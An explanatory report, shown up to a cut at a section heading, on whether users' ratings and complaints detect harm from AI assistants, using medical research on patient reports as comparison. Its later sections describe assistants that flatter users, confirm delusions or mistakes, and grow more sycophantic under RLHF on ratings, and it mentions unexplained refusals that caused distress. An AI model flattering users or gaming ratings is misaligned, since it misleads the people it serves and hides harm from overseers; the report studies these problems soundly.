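# Can users' own safety reports detect real harm from AI assistants?

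## What users report and what it means to detect a harm

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that make them, university researchers, pollsters and campaign groups all collect users' opinions of them. A user report is anything a user says about an assistant's safety or quality, from a click on a thumbs-up to a questionnaire or a written complaint. These reports are inexpensive to collect and come from people who saw the assistant's answer firsthand, but they are not necessarily good evidence of harm, because a person can like an answer that injures them or feel uneasy about a harmless one.

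### The kinds of user report

The most familiar way to report a problem with an AI response is to click thumbs down. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found some way of giving feedback in 32 of them. Typically the user clicks thumbs up or down under a response and may then pick from preset complaints or type a comment. All the products with presets covered quality (relevance, accuracy, tone), but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content, and not always on the first screen. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, someone who wants to report a dangerous answer taps thumbs down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". A thumbs-down without further detail could therefore mean that the answer was dull or that it was dangerous. When Frik and colleagues asked 13 eBay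 users to report imagined problems with an AI feature, some of those with a serious problem skipped the thumbs and looked for a report menu or customer support, often because they thought the thumbs were only for voting.

Companies use these clicks mostly in bulk. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests a new version of a model on a small number of users and compares thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage. For one update, OpenAI also trained the model on the thumbs. The help page *Is my data used for model training?* says that Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user clicks either thumb. Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback and does not combine the feedback with the user's other chats. This is good for privacy, but it makes it hard to find out what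 later happened to the person who clicked.

Researchers who want more detail than a click provides pay people to talk to an assistant and then fill in a form. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, the systems that underlie assistants. Participants then used sliders to rate the response they had liked best. The average score for the statement that the response "was safe and doesn't risk harm to myself and others" was 85.1 on a scale from 1 to 100. But participants were rating their own favourite response after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, so their scores could not reflect any later effects of the advice on them.

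In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) of Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, had 23,404 people talk to two unnamed models side by side and choose a winner on several dimensions. Only 10% of the comparisons for overall winner ended in a tie, compared with 65% for "Trust, Ethics & Safety". The higher rate may mean that most of the conversations, on topics the participants chose, raised no question of safety, or that the models did differ and people couldn't see it.

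Trust scales are psychology questionnaires, used mostly by researchers. The most common one has twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the AI", which people score from 1 to 7. Seven are about trust and five about distrust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it on 1,485 people, who watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one performing well and the other badly. Trust scores were far higher for the systems that performed well. But the bad chatbot made obvious mistakes, getting wrong whether 50 is bigger than 5000 and what colour the sky is. The scale therefore detects failures that anyone can see, but the study doesn't show whether it detects less obvious ones.

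Researchers can also ask people whether something bad happened. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a test of a tool meant to raise awareness of risks during a chat, researchers asked participants whether they had received or followed AI advice that "seemed incorrect, misleading, or potentially harmful". Respondents could report only the bad advice they recognised. In *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024), Chandra, Naik and colleagues surveyed 283 people about a bad psychological experience with a chatbot. In 51% of the 290 accounts they analysed, the experience had interfered with daily activities, and in 7.6% the effects had lasted up to a year or more. But they recruited people because they had been hurt, so the survey can't show how common such harm is.

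*Ask ChatGPT* (2025) cites a survey of Americans in which 70% of users called ChatGPT helpful and 10% said that following its guidance had harmed them. Some users may well have given both answers. Some other survey questions measure how much people worry about harm rather than whether they have experienced it. In *LLMs for health* (2026), for instance, participants rated ten possible risks of a health chatbot, such as a leak of private information.

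Finally, there are complaints, which users make unprompted to a company or someone else when something goes wrong. OpenAI has a web form for this, but complaints may get little response. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published its finding under the title *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. People other than the user can also complain. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which gathered 185 reports, had a separate set of questions for parents, siblings and partners, including whether the affected person had come to think the AI was conscious or alive.

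### Satisfaction, trust, perceived safety and harm

Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner asks an assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for his back pain. The assistant gives him a friendly, confident yes, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding. He is satisfied because the answer was quick and was the one he hoped for. His trust, meaning his attitude towards the assistant, rises a little. If a form asked him, he would mark the conversation as safe. His answer would reflect perceived safety, which is how safe a user judges an assistant to be, whatever its actual effects. Ten days later his stomach bleeds, and he may or may not connect the bleeding with the chat.

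A thumbs-up from this man would be an honest report of satisfaction, and would mislead only if someone counted it as evidence about the bleeding. Careful experimenters ask about such things separately. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants used separate items to rate the quality of a response, their trust in the model and their likelihood of using it again.

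Trust also differs from reliance, which is what the user does with the advice (here, swallowing the pill). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and argues that trust scores do not show whether people rely on it appropriately. One person may trust a system because it agrees with them, without checking it, while another may distrust it but have to use it anyway. Overreliance means following or depending on an assistant more than its accuracy, or the user's own interests, justify. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, recommends measuring trust, reliance and dependency separately.

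Harm, unlike the others, is a matter of fact rather than opinion. It is a worse outcome, for the user or someone else, than would have occurred without the assistant's behaviour, whether or not anyone noticed. That comparison is hard to make. Without the assistant, the man might have asked a pharmacist and stayed well. He might also have taken the ibuprofen without asking anybody, in which case the assistant's bad answer left him no worse off. He can't observe what would have happened, so even a sincere "it harmed me" is partly a guess about causes.

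### Which harms a user could notice

Users can report a harm only if they have some way of knowing about it. That depends largely on how noticeable the harm is, whether it happens immediately or later, and whether it affects them or other people.

| Harm | Can the user notice it? | When it comes | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insulting or frightening reply | Yes | At once | The user |
| A wrong answer in a fluent, certain manner | Only with outside knowledge, or once it fails | Often later | The user, sometimes others |
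| A personal message the assistant wrote and the user regrets sending | Usually afterwards | Hours or days later | The user and the recipient |
| Less and less contact with other people | Slowly, if at all | Over months | The user, friends and family |
| A delusion that the assistant confirmed | Often not, though relatives may | Over weeks or months | The user and the family |
| Assurance that the user was right in a quarrel | Rarely | Later | Mainly the other party |

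Thumbs ratings suit the insult in the top row, because it is over by the time the user reaches the button beside the answer. Regret over a sent message comes after the user would have rated the draft. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, describes users who sent messages that the assistant had drafted and afterwards said things like "it wasn't me". A questionnaire some weeks later could detect such cases, but a thumbs rating on the draft probably would not. Even a later questionnaire may miss a delusion, because the belief feels true to the person who holds it, which is one good reason to collect accounts from relatives. The other person in the quarrel never sees the chat, so they cannot rate it.

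### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Medicine's standard way of describing how well a test finds a disease also applies to user reports. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are harmful, and users flag 60 of the harmful ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by users | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
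| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that reports flag, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that reports do not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 60 of 150, or 40%. A safety team that read only the flagged conversations would find mostly false alarms and miss 40 of the harmful conversations. Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, which is how common the harm is, and falls as the harm gets rarer.

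These reports carry information because users flag 60% of harmful conversations and only 10% of harmless ones. If users flagged 10% of both, flagged conversations would be no more likely to be harmful than unflagged ones.

User reports can be worse than uninformative. Suppose users flag the same 90 harmless conversations but only 5 of the harmful ones, because the harmful ones were pleasant. Then 5 of the 95 flagged conversations are harmful, or about 5%, compared with 10% of all conversations, so a complaint is evidence that a conversation was harmless. Ratings mislead in the same way when harmful conversations score better than harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found thumbs-up rates above the baseline in conversations with a marked potential to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions. A company that only monitors such feedback will miss harms, but one that trains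 a model to earn good ratings could end up producing more of them.

Treating high ratings as a sign of harm would work only if every harm raised ratings, which doesn't seem to be the case. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong. Users may give a thumbs-down to insults but a thumbs-up to harmful flattery.

### What to check reports against

Calculating any of these percentages requires a reference standard, which is a way to decide which conversations were harmful without using the reports. The four main candidates are all less reliable than a biopsy.

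In expert review, qualified people read the conversation and judge it. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations, most of them with a user at some risk of suicide. Although the clinicians had trained on a common scoring guide, they disagreed with one another about 25% of the time. In the most frequent disagreement, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". Reviewers also judge how the assistant behaved, not what happened to the user afterwards.

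Measured outcomes come closer to detecting harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with artificial characters, and contacted them again about a year later to see how their well-being had changed. Only 439 answered. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people, but such corrections rest on assumptions about who drops out. The main weakness is that a person whose well-being fell over the year might have declined just as much without the chatbot.

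A randomised comparison deals with this directly by letting chance decide who gets the assistant, but trials are slow and laborious. The seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) needed daily meal logs from participants and daily checks by the team, and the chatbot temporarily lost access to the food data partway through. A more serious limitation for checking users' reports is that a trial measures a difference between groups. It can show that an assistant made people worse off on average without identifying who was harmed, which we need to know to measure the reports' sensitivity.

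Having a language model read and label transcripts is relatively inexpensive, and Sharma and colleagues used this method on 1.5 million conversations. But transcripts don't show what happens after a conversation ends, so they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. The labels also contain mistakes. Bentley and colleagues tested four models as judges, and the models matched between 77% and 85% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of high potential for harm. If a user complains about a case the classifier missed, the complaint will count as a false alarm even though the user was right.

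### Three views

One view is that users catch harms nobody else records, because they know what happened after the chat ended. Another is that users miss harm when they rate answers, and sometimes rate harmful answers highly, because they judge how an answer felt when they read it. A third is that user reports become useful once researchers have validated them the way medicine validates patients' questionnaires about their own health.

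## The case that users catch harms nobody else records

A transcript contains only what the user typed and what the assistant answered. The user also knows why they asked, what they left out, what they did afterwards and how it turned out. If the man on the blood thinner ends up in hospital, the hospital will record a bleeding stomach, while the AI company will have a transcript of an ordinary chat about back pain. He is the only person who could connect the two. On this view, a company that relies on transcripts, expert reviewers and test questions will miss some of the harm its assistant does unless it hears from the people harmed.

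Medicine is a good place to test the idea because hospitals keep records that researchers can compare with patients' accounts. The argument for listening to patients is also similar to the one for listening to users. *Against the silence*, a study of a patient survey about safety in hospital, points out that patients are the only people present at every treatment and consultation. Each doctor or nurse sees only part of the care, and usually none of them sees what happens after the patient goes home.

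### Patients' accounts and hospital records

Researchers who ask patients directly find a lot of harm that is missing from medical records. *Patient safety in primary care* (Kavanagh and Cormier, 2023) describes a study in which Weissman and colleagues interviewed 998 people who had been in hospital in Massachusetts. Physicians then checked the interviews and the medical records for adverse events, which are injuries caused by care rather than by illness. They found at least one in the interviews of 23% of patients, but in the records of only 11%. The records contained 11 serious events that better care could have prevented, about a third of the 32 found in total. The other 21 appeared only in the interviews, and in nine of these the symptoms began after the patient had left hospital.

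The interviews also missed roughly half of the 110 or so patients whose records showed an adverse event. This estimate comes from the two percentages and the agreement between the two sources, which had a kappa of 0.20 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Together, these figures imply that only about 50 patients had an adverse event in both sources. Some of the patients the interviews missed had probably forgotten, since they were interviewed 6 to 12 months after going home, and others may never have known. The physicians also had to rely on patients' memories for the events that appeared only in interviews, so a few of those may not have happened as described.

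Kavanagh and Cormier report that in a larger survey, of 2,582 patients, 29% described "negative effects" of their hospital care, and physicians who reviewed these cases classed 71% of them as adverse events. The 71% shows that patients were usually credible, but not that nobody else had noticed the harms, although AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, treats the result as evidence that patients can identify harms other methods may miss. A smaller study that Kavanagh and Cormier cite gives more direct evidence of unrecorded harm. Weingart and colleagues interviewed 228 hospital patients and found that only 55% of the adverse events they uncovered were in the patient's medical record, and none were in the hospital's incident reporting system.

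Patients seem much less useful for detecting harm when hospitals wait for them to complain. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) used 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals, in which reviewers had found 498 adverse events affecting 441 patients. They searched the hospitals' complaints, legal claims and staff incident reports for the same patients and found reports about 348 of them. Only 16 patients had a report that matched an adverse event in their record, which was 3.6% of the patients with adverse events (the sensitivity) and 4.6% of the patients with reports (the positive predictive value).

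These figures weaken the view less than they seem to, because most of the reports came from staff. Of the 422 reports about these patients, staff filed 353, and 12 of those (3%) matched an adverse event. Patients and relatives filed 69, and 11 of those reports (16%) matched. One event appeared in both a patient's report and a staff report, so patients contributed information that the staff system didn't have.

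The matching rule was also strict, since a report counted only if it concerned the same event as the record or a related one. By the study's own numbers, 62 of the 348 people with a report on any subject (18%) had suffered an adverse event, compared with under 8% of everyone else. That may be partly because very ill patients with long stays have more reports and more adverse events. But it suggests that a complaint about, say, a rude doctor can be a sign of an adverse event even when it describes a different problem.

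Complaints are still a poor way to measure harm. All the reporting systems together missed 480 of the 498 events. Because overlap is low, each patient report is likely to add a case that the records or the staff missed, but a hospital that counted only reports would miss nearly all the events in the records. Records are incomplete too, so some apparent false alarms may have been real injuries. Sha'aban, Torrens-Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Coproducing data-driven organisational safety with patients* that neither source is a gold standard.

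The gap between Massachusetts and the Netherlands probably arose because the American researchers asked people about problems, while the Dutch hospitals waited for people to report them. Sha'aban and colleagues describe a British survey during the COVID-19 pandemic in which asking also worked, with 1,363 of 13,604 participants reporting a safety concern. A thumbs-down button or complaint form for an AI assistant works like the Dutch system, because it depends on the user noticing a problem, knowing where to report it and taking the trouble.

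*Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* (Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues, 2008) compared five methods over five months in two Dutch practices. A waiting-room questionnaire identified 27 events, more than any other method. The doctors' own reports identified 20, a check of 150 random records 11, the pharmacist's reports 6 and the records of patients who had died 4. No two methods identified the same event. But the questionnaire was anonymous and only 91 people filled it in, while the 150 records came from more than 4,000 patients who had visited the practices. The lack of overlap should be read with caution, because the methods mostly covered different people and were unlikely to identify the same events.

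The patients and the reviewers of their medical notes were also looking for different things. Patients most often mentioned a breach of confidentiality, followed by a lack of respect, and almost 60% of the events they reported involved psychological harm or a loss of trust. Reviewers would have little chance of finding those in the notes. Whether the questionnaire produced many false alarms or the records missed harm depends on whether harm includes distress or only physical injury.

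### Side effects that doctors miss

Cancer treatment allows a closer comparison, because doctors and patients report on the same symptoms in the same people. Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues (2015), in *Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment*, combined data on 1,090 patients from three randomised trials. After each treatment cycle, patients filled in a questionnaire and doctors a form, which had six side effects in common. Doctors recorded no nausea for 41% of the patients who reported it, and no loss of appetite for 74% of those who reported that. Even among patients who chose the strongest answer, "very much", doctors missed 13% of those with vomiting and 50% of those with loss of appetite.

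The doctors' form listed each symptom, so a lack of prompting doesn't explain the omissions. Doctors may sometimes have blamed the cancer instead of the drugs, which would be reasonable for loss of appetite. That explanation is less convincing for hair loss, which they failed to record in 65% of the patients who reported it.

Patients also left out side effects that doctors recorded. Doctors noted vomiting in 256 patients, and 107 of them had not reported any. Part of the reason is probably that the questionnaire asked only about the past week, whereas doctors reported on a whole cycle of three or four weeks. Vomiting usually comes in the first days after treatment. A badly timed question can therefore miss even something as memorable as vomiting, and a thumbs button that appears seconds after an answer will miss much more.

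Recent studies still find a gap between the side effects doctors report and those patients report. In *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors*, doctors missed 70% of the joint pain, 68% of the fatigue and 57% of the rashes that patients reported, but only 13% of the vomiting. *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity in early-stage breast cancer* (2026) also found that doctors' and patients' reports differed only slightly on vomiting but more on fatigue and pain. Doctors therefore miss visible side effects, such as rashes, as well as ones that only the patient feels.

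*Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses* found that when either a patient or their doctor reported a severe side effect, the other almost always didn't. Across 2,076 assessments of 122 patients, they disagreed about whether a side effect was severe in 27 cases and agreed that it was severe in only one. The overall disagreement rate was just 1.3% because severe side effects were rare.

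Better information helps patients only if someone acts on it. In *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*, Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017) tested whether reporting symptoms helps patients by randomly assigning 766 people with advanced cancer to either usual care or an online reporting system. According to the review *Remote Oncology Care*, the system prompted patients every week to report on 12 common symptoms and emailed a nurse if one was severe or had become much worse. Quality of life improved for 34% of the patients who used the system, compared with 18% of those receiving usual care. Fewer of the system's users went to the emergency department (34% compared with 41%), and their median survival was longer (31.2 months compared with 26.0).

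A larger trial did not repeat the finding that weekly symptom questionnaires extended life by five months. Basch, Schrag and colleagues (2025), in *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment*, assigned 52 cancer practices either to weekly symptom surveys with alerts or to usual care. According to HealthDay's *Patient-Reported Symptom Monitoring Aids Cancer Treatment Outcomes* (2025), survival among the 1,191 patients did not differ between the groups, but those who reported their symptoms went longer before their first emergency visit. The University of North Carolina's *Electronic reporting of symptoms by cancer patients can improve quality of life* reports that they also had a better quality of life.

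The survival result is therefore doubtful, but the other two benefits have appeared in both trials. Those two benefits are fairly good evidence that patients were telling the clinics useful things the clinics would otherwise have learned late or not at all. However, the trials tested the questionnaire and the nurse together, so a company that collects similar reports from chatbot users and has nobody to respond to them shouldn't expect the same benefits.

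### What chatbot users describe

Most research on AI assistants collects users' accounts and sorts them, and none of it is quite like the comparison of interviews with hospital records. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) gathered 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots from the discussion site Reddit. They used a language model to pick out the risks that people mentioned and sort them into seven categories from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On a sample of 200 entries that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model chose the right category 87% of the time.

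| NIST category | Share of reported risks | Example from users |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58% | ChatGPT invented academic articles that someone then cited in testimony |
| Accountable and transparent | 16% | A user could open the Gemini app only by searching for it in the app store |
| Secure and resilient | 9% | Gemini would agree that eggs are a dairy product if a user insisted |
| Safe | 6% | ChatGPT suggested turning off a security feature across a whole website |
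| Fair | 5% | A user with cancer felt that ChatGPT was blaming their diet and exercise |
| Privacy | 4% | Gemini users lost their chat history if they refused to let Google train on it |
| Explainable and interpretable | 1% | A chatbot gave an answer with no clear account of its reasoning |

Much of this is bad service, and some of it, like the missing app icon, is hardly a risk at all. The "safe" category is small but has the best evidence for this view. One user with ADHD noticed that chatbots never questioned the idea that the user "couldn't do something" and always tried to work around it. An expert reading any one of those conversations might well judge it helpful. If there was harm, it came from the repetition, and only the user was there for every conversation. Another user wrote that an update to a chatbot's personality was like watching a friend being "slowly lobotomized". A reviewer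 could read every reply from the new version without finding anything offensive or false.

Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied two Reddit forums about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction. They sorted posts into 14 themes and then five broader dimensions of psychological risk: trouble regulating one's own use, loss of control, attempts to make sense of AI, fears that spread through the community, and technical risk and recovery. Trouble regulating use was the largest, at 39% of the 1,185 posts in their breakdown. It included posts from people who had relapsed after trying to quit and from a user who had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with one chatbot. Another user was still distressed after quitting AI.

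Many of the other posts were about human extinction, lost jobs or fake videos, rather than harm that had happened to the writer. These fears can be distressing, and one person described being "genuinely terrified" after listening to experts on AI risk. But that terror didn't come from anything the assistant had said to them, so the post provides little evidence about whether users detect harm from assistants.

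The survey of 283 people by Chandra and colleagues offers more relevant evidence for this view because it asked about particular bad experiences. The researchers used the answers to list 19 harmful AI behaviours, 21 psychological effects and 15 features of the user's situation that could make things better or worse. Some of the behaviours are obviously harmful, such as disrespect, but a developer might count others as good conduct. One participant asked for ways to reduce anxiety, and the assistant refused without properly explaining why, which made the anxiety worse. Others complained of relentless positivity, including one who was worried about a friendship and found that the assistant brushed the worry aside.

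The survey also showed why a person's situation matters. One participant with a history of schizophrenia told an assistant about noises at home. The assistant suggested the illness might be the cause, and the participant began to distrust their own senses. Another participant described potentially harmful diet plans for someone with an eating disorder. If the person had not mentioned the disorder in the chat, a reviewer might have seen only ordinary diet advice.

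All three studies argue that laboratory research overlooks problems like these. Zhu and colleagues write that standard safety benchmarks leave out emotional reliance that grows gradually and distress after a refusal. Distress after a refusal is probably the clearest case, since many safety tests count a refusal as a success and don't measure how the person felt about it. The usual benchmarks also score single answers, so they would miss what happened to the user with ADHD.

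Still, none of the three studies ran laboratory tests on the same assistants or had experts read the same conversations. They show that users describe harms that tests were not designed to detect, but not how much of the total harm tests miss. To measure that, researchers could copy Weissman and colleagues' approach by interviewing a sample of users, having clinicians read the same people's transcripts, and counting the harms that appear in each.

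Once users have pointed to a problem, such as needless refusals or excessive flattery, researchers can write a test for it. Users noticed excessive flattery in a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI then withdrew in 2025. Users are therefore valuable as an early warning, even if a test is later better for routine monitoring.

Users also rarely report some of the risks that researchers study intensively. Privacy, fairness and explainability together made up less than 10% of the risks in the Reddit data. Li and colleagues suggest that users notice immediate, visible failures, while harms such as those to privacy can be too subtle to attract attention. Users may also know about these risks and not mind them much. One Reddit user guessed that the average person wants a summary, not the chatbot's whole reasoning.

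### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

Patients are almost never wrong about feeling sick, and their own reports are the best reference standard available for nausea, pain and fatigue. This is why the cancer studies count it as the doctor's error when a patient reports a symptom the doctor didn't record. Some harms from chatbots are similar. A person who feels humiliated by a reply or misses a chatbot that has changed knows it directly, and an expert who found the transcript harmless couldn't correct them about the feeling. The expert might reasonably question the cause, though. Zhu and colleagues admit that distress linked to AI often occurs together with other mental health problems, and that forum posts can't show whether the chatbot caused the distress, made it worse or was a way of coping with it.

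False beliefs are different, because users don't directly feel that something is wrong. The user who reported ChatGPT's advice to turn off a website's security feature could do so because they understood that it was dangerous. A beginner who followed the advice would have made their website less secure without noticing anything to report. So reports of bad advice come mostly from people who knew enough to avoid the harm or who found out later. Chandra and colleagues do list reinforced false beliefs among the effects that participants reported, presumably after they had changed their minds.

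Hospital patients have the same problem to a lesser degree. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues note that patients may not realise that their care has injured them, since it's hard to tell an injury from the progress of the illness. But a hospital patient has seen a doctor, whose notes may record what the patient missed. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on money or medicine at home often leaves no second record, so any harm they don't notice may go unrecorded.

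Forum posts also have no denominator, because Li and colleagues counted complaints without knowing how many conversations they came from. The 6% in the "safe" category is a share of the risks people wrote about, and the same figure could arise if one conversation in a hundred were unsafe or one in a million. Comparing products doesn't help much either. ChatGPT attracted more safety complaints than its overall share of reports would predict, while Claude attracted more about security and resilience, particularly service interruptions. That could reflect real differences between the products or differences in what people use them for. The 39% in the study by Zhu and colleagues is even harder to interpret, because people go to a forum about chatbot addiction specifically to discuss that problem.

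Weissman and colleagues could estimate that 23% of patients had an adverse event because they asked a random sample of former hospital patients the same questions, including those whose stays had gone well. A survey of assistant users would need the same kind of sample to estimate a rate of harm. Even then, it would measure only the harm that users had noticed, which could be a small part of the total when the harm is a false belief.

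## The case that ratings miss harm or reward it

A user who doesn't notice a harm may also give the answer a thumbs-up, and the company then counts the harmful conversation as a success. People who distrust ratings as evidence of safety argue roughly as follows:

1. A rating records how an exchange felt to the user at the time.
2. Some harms feel good at the time, and others feel like nothing.
3. Ratings can therefore stay level, or even rise, as harm increases.
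4. If a company trains an assistant to earn good ratings, the gap between how good it seems and how safe it is will widen.

The argument rests on the empirical claim that some harms feel good or feel like nothing. No study is needed to accept that such harms exist, since the man on the blood thinner was pleased with his answer, but only data can show how common they are compared with harms that annoy people, such as insults. The claim about what a rating records is almost true by definition for a thumbs-up, but less true for a questionnaire some weeks later, when the user may know how things turned out.

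Ratings *can* therefore rise with harm. Whether they do for a particular assistant is another empirical question, and the evidence includes thumbs-up rates in conversations with Claude and experiments with flattering assistants. The claim about training also requires that raters prefer the harmful answers to the harmless ones the assistant could have given. If they prefer the harmless ones, training on their ratings should reduce harm.

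### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

People in medicine have argued about this for more than a decade, because American health plans use patients' ratings to judge doctors and sometimes to set their pay. The best-known study, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), used a national survey of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. Patients said how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the five answers into one score and divided the patients into four groups, from least to most satisfied.

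Death records could be checked for 36,428 of these patients, 1,396 of whom died over an average follow-up of 3.9 years. After adjustment for age, income, illness, earlier use of health care and other factors, the most satisfied group had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53). The most satisfied patients also cost about 9% more to treat the following year and were more likely to be admitted to hospital.

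Fenton and colleagues suggested that patients often ask for tests and drugs they don't need, that doctors who agree get better ratings, and that the extra treatment sometimes injures people. An assistant that tells users what they want to hear would be a close parallel. But the survey didn't record whether anyone had received unnecessary treatment. Another possible explanation is that very ill patients get more attention from their doctors and are grateful for it. The researchers tried to rule this out by excluding patients in poor health with three or more chronic diseases, and the hazard ratio rose to 1.44. However, the two middle groups had almost the same risk as the least satisfied, so risk did not rise steadily with satisfaction.

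Xu, Buta and colleagues (2014), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, reanalysed data from the same survey. They separated deaths that medical care could have prevented from those it could not, such as deaths from advanced pancreatic cancer. Satisfaction had a statistically significant association with the unpreventable deaths but not with the preventable ones, which would be surprising if bad treatment explained the association.

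This objection is weaker than it sounds. In a 2015 talk, *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, Ron Hays, one of the researchers behind the reanalysis, reported nearly the same hazard ratios in the most satisfied group for unpreventable deaths (1.26) and preventable ones (1.23). Only 21% of the 1,287 deaths in the reanalysis, or about 270, were preventable, and with so few deaths an increase of that size could easily be chance. So the reanalysis doesn't rule out extra preventable deaths among satisfied patients. It does suggest that something other than treatment links satisfaction and death, since the link also appears where treatment could have made little difference.

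The objection about timing is stronger. More than half of the deaths came over two years after the patient answered the questions, and more than half of patients had moved to a different satisfaction group within a year. Patients in the top group both times had a hazard ratio of 1.09 compared with those in the bottom group both times, which is indistinguishable from no difference. Of the five questions, only the one about doctors spending enough time was significantly associated with mortality, which fits the explanation that sicker patients get longer appointments.

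*Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant et al., 2019), by members of the original team, used a larger sample of 92,952 respondents to the same annual survey between 2000 and 2015, which partly overlaps the earlier sample. When the study adjusted only for social and demographic differences, it found no association between satisfaction and death within two years. When it also adjusted for health status, which is roughly the standard adjustment for these questions, the most satisfied group had a 57% higher risk of death than the least satisfied. Further adjustment for smoking, disease and use of health care did not weaken the association, but it held only for women.

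One reading is that healthy people are both more satisfied and less likely to die, which hides the danger until researchers compare people in similar health. But people's ratings of their own health are also subjective, and a cheerful person may rate both their doctor and their health generously. Among patients who report good health, the satisfied ones could therefore be sicker than they think, which would produce the same result without any harmful treatment.

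Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) tested the supposed mechanism directly in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*. They measured how much unnecessary care the patients of 100,743 American primary care practitioners received, such as scans for simple back pain or prostate tests for men over 75. They took the ratings from a separate sample of each practitioner's patients, so that a very ill and grateful patient could not affect both measures. They then divided the practitioners into ten groups, from least to most unnecessary care. Patients in the groups with more unnecessary care rated waiting times less favourably, but the other average ratings differed by at most 0.058 points out of 10 between any two groups.

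This is good evidence against the idea that patients reward unnecessary treatment. But they didn't give lower ratings for it either, so a hospital that looked only at ratings would not have known which doctors' patients were getting it. Ratings do carry some information about quality. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, a review by Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), found that better patient experiences go with better clinical outcomes and better safety in hospitals. The medical evidence therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that ratings can miss harm than to the claim that they reward it.

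### How ratings become part of an assistant

Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for back pain. AI companies can create a similar incentive more directly, by training a model on people's ratings. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers, and developers use this preference data to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices and score any answer. They then adjust the assistant to give high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The raters may be paid annotators or ordinary users.

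Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how hard the developer pushes for reward. A common kind of reward model turns people's choices into scores. If people choose one answer over another 60% of the time, the first scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

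Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's mistake in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. With β at 1, training raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 39%. With β at 5, the share reaches 76%, so a mild preference among raters leads the assistant to agree with the mistake most of the time. But if raters choose the correction 60% of the time, training with β at 5 cuts the share to about 5%.

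Shapira and colleagues tested which case is more common by taking factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and using publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The correcting replies scored higher on average for most questions, but the agreeing replies scored higher for roughly 30% to 40%. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement with the user's mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others.

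The researchers also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. If they are right, thumbs ratings are especially prone to the bias, since they nearly always come from the person who asked.

### More convincing but no more correct

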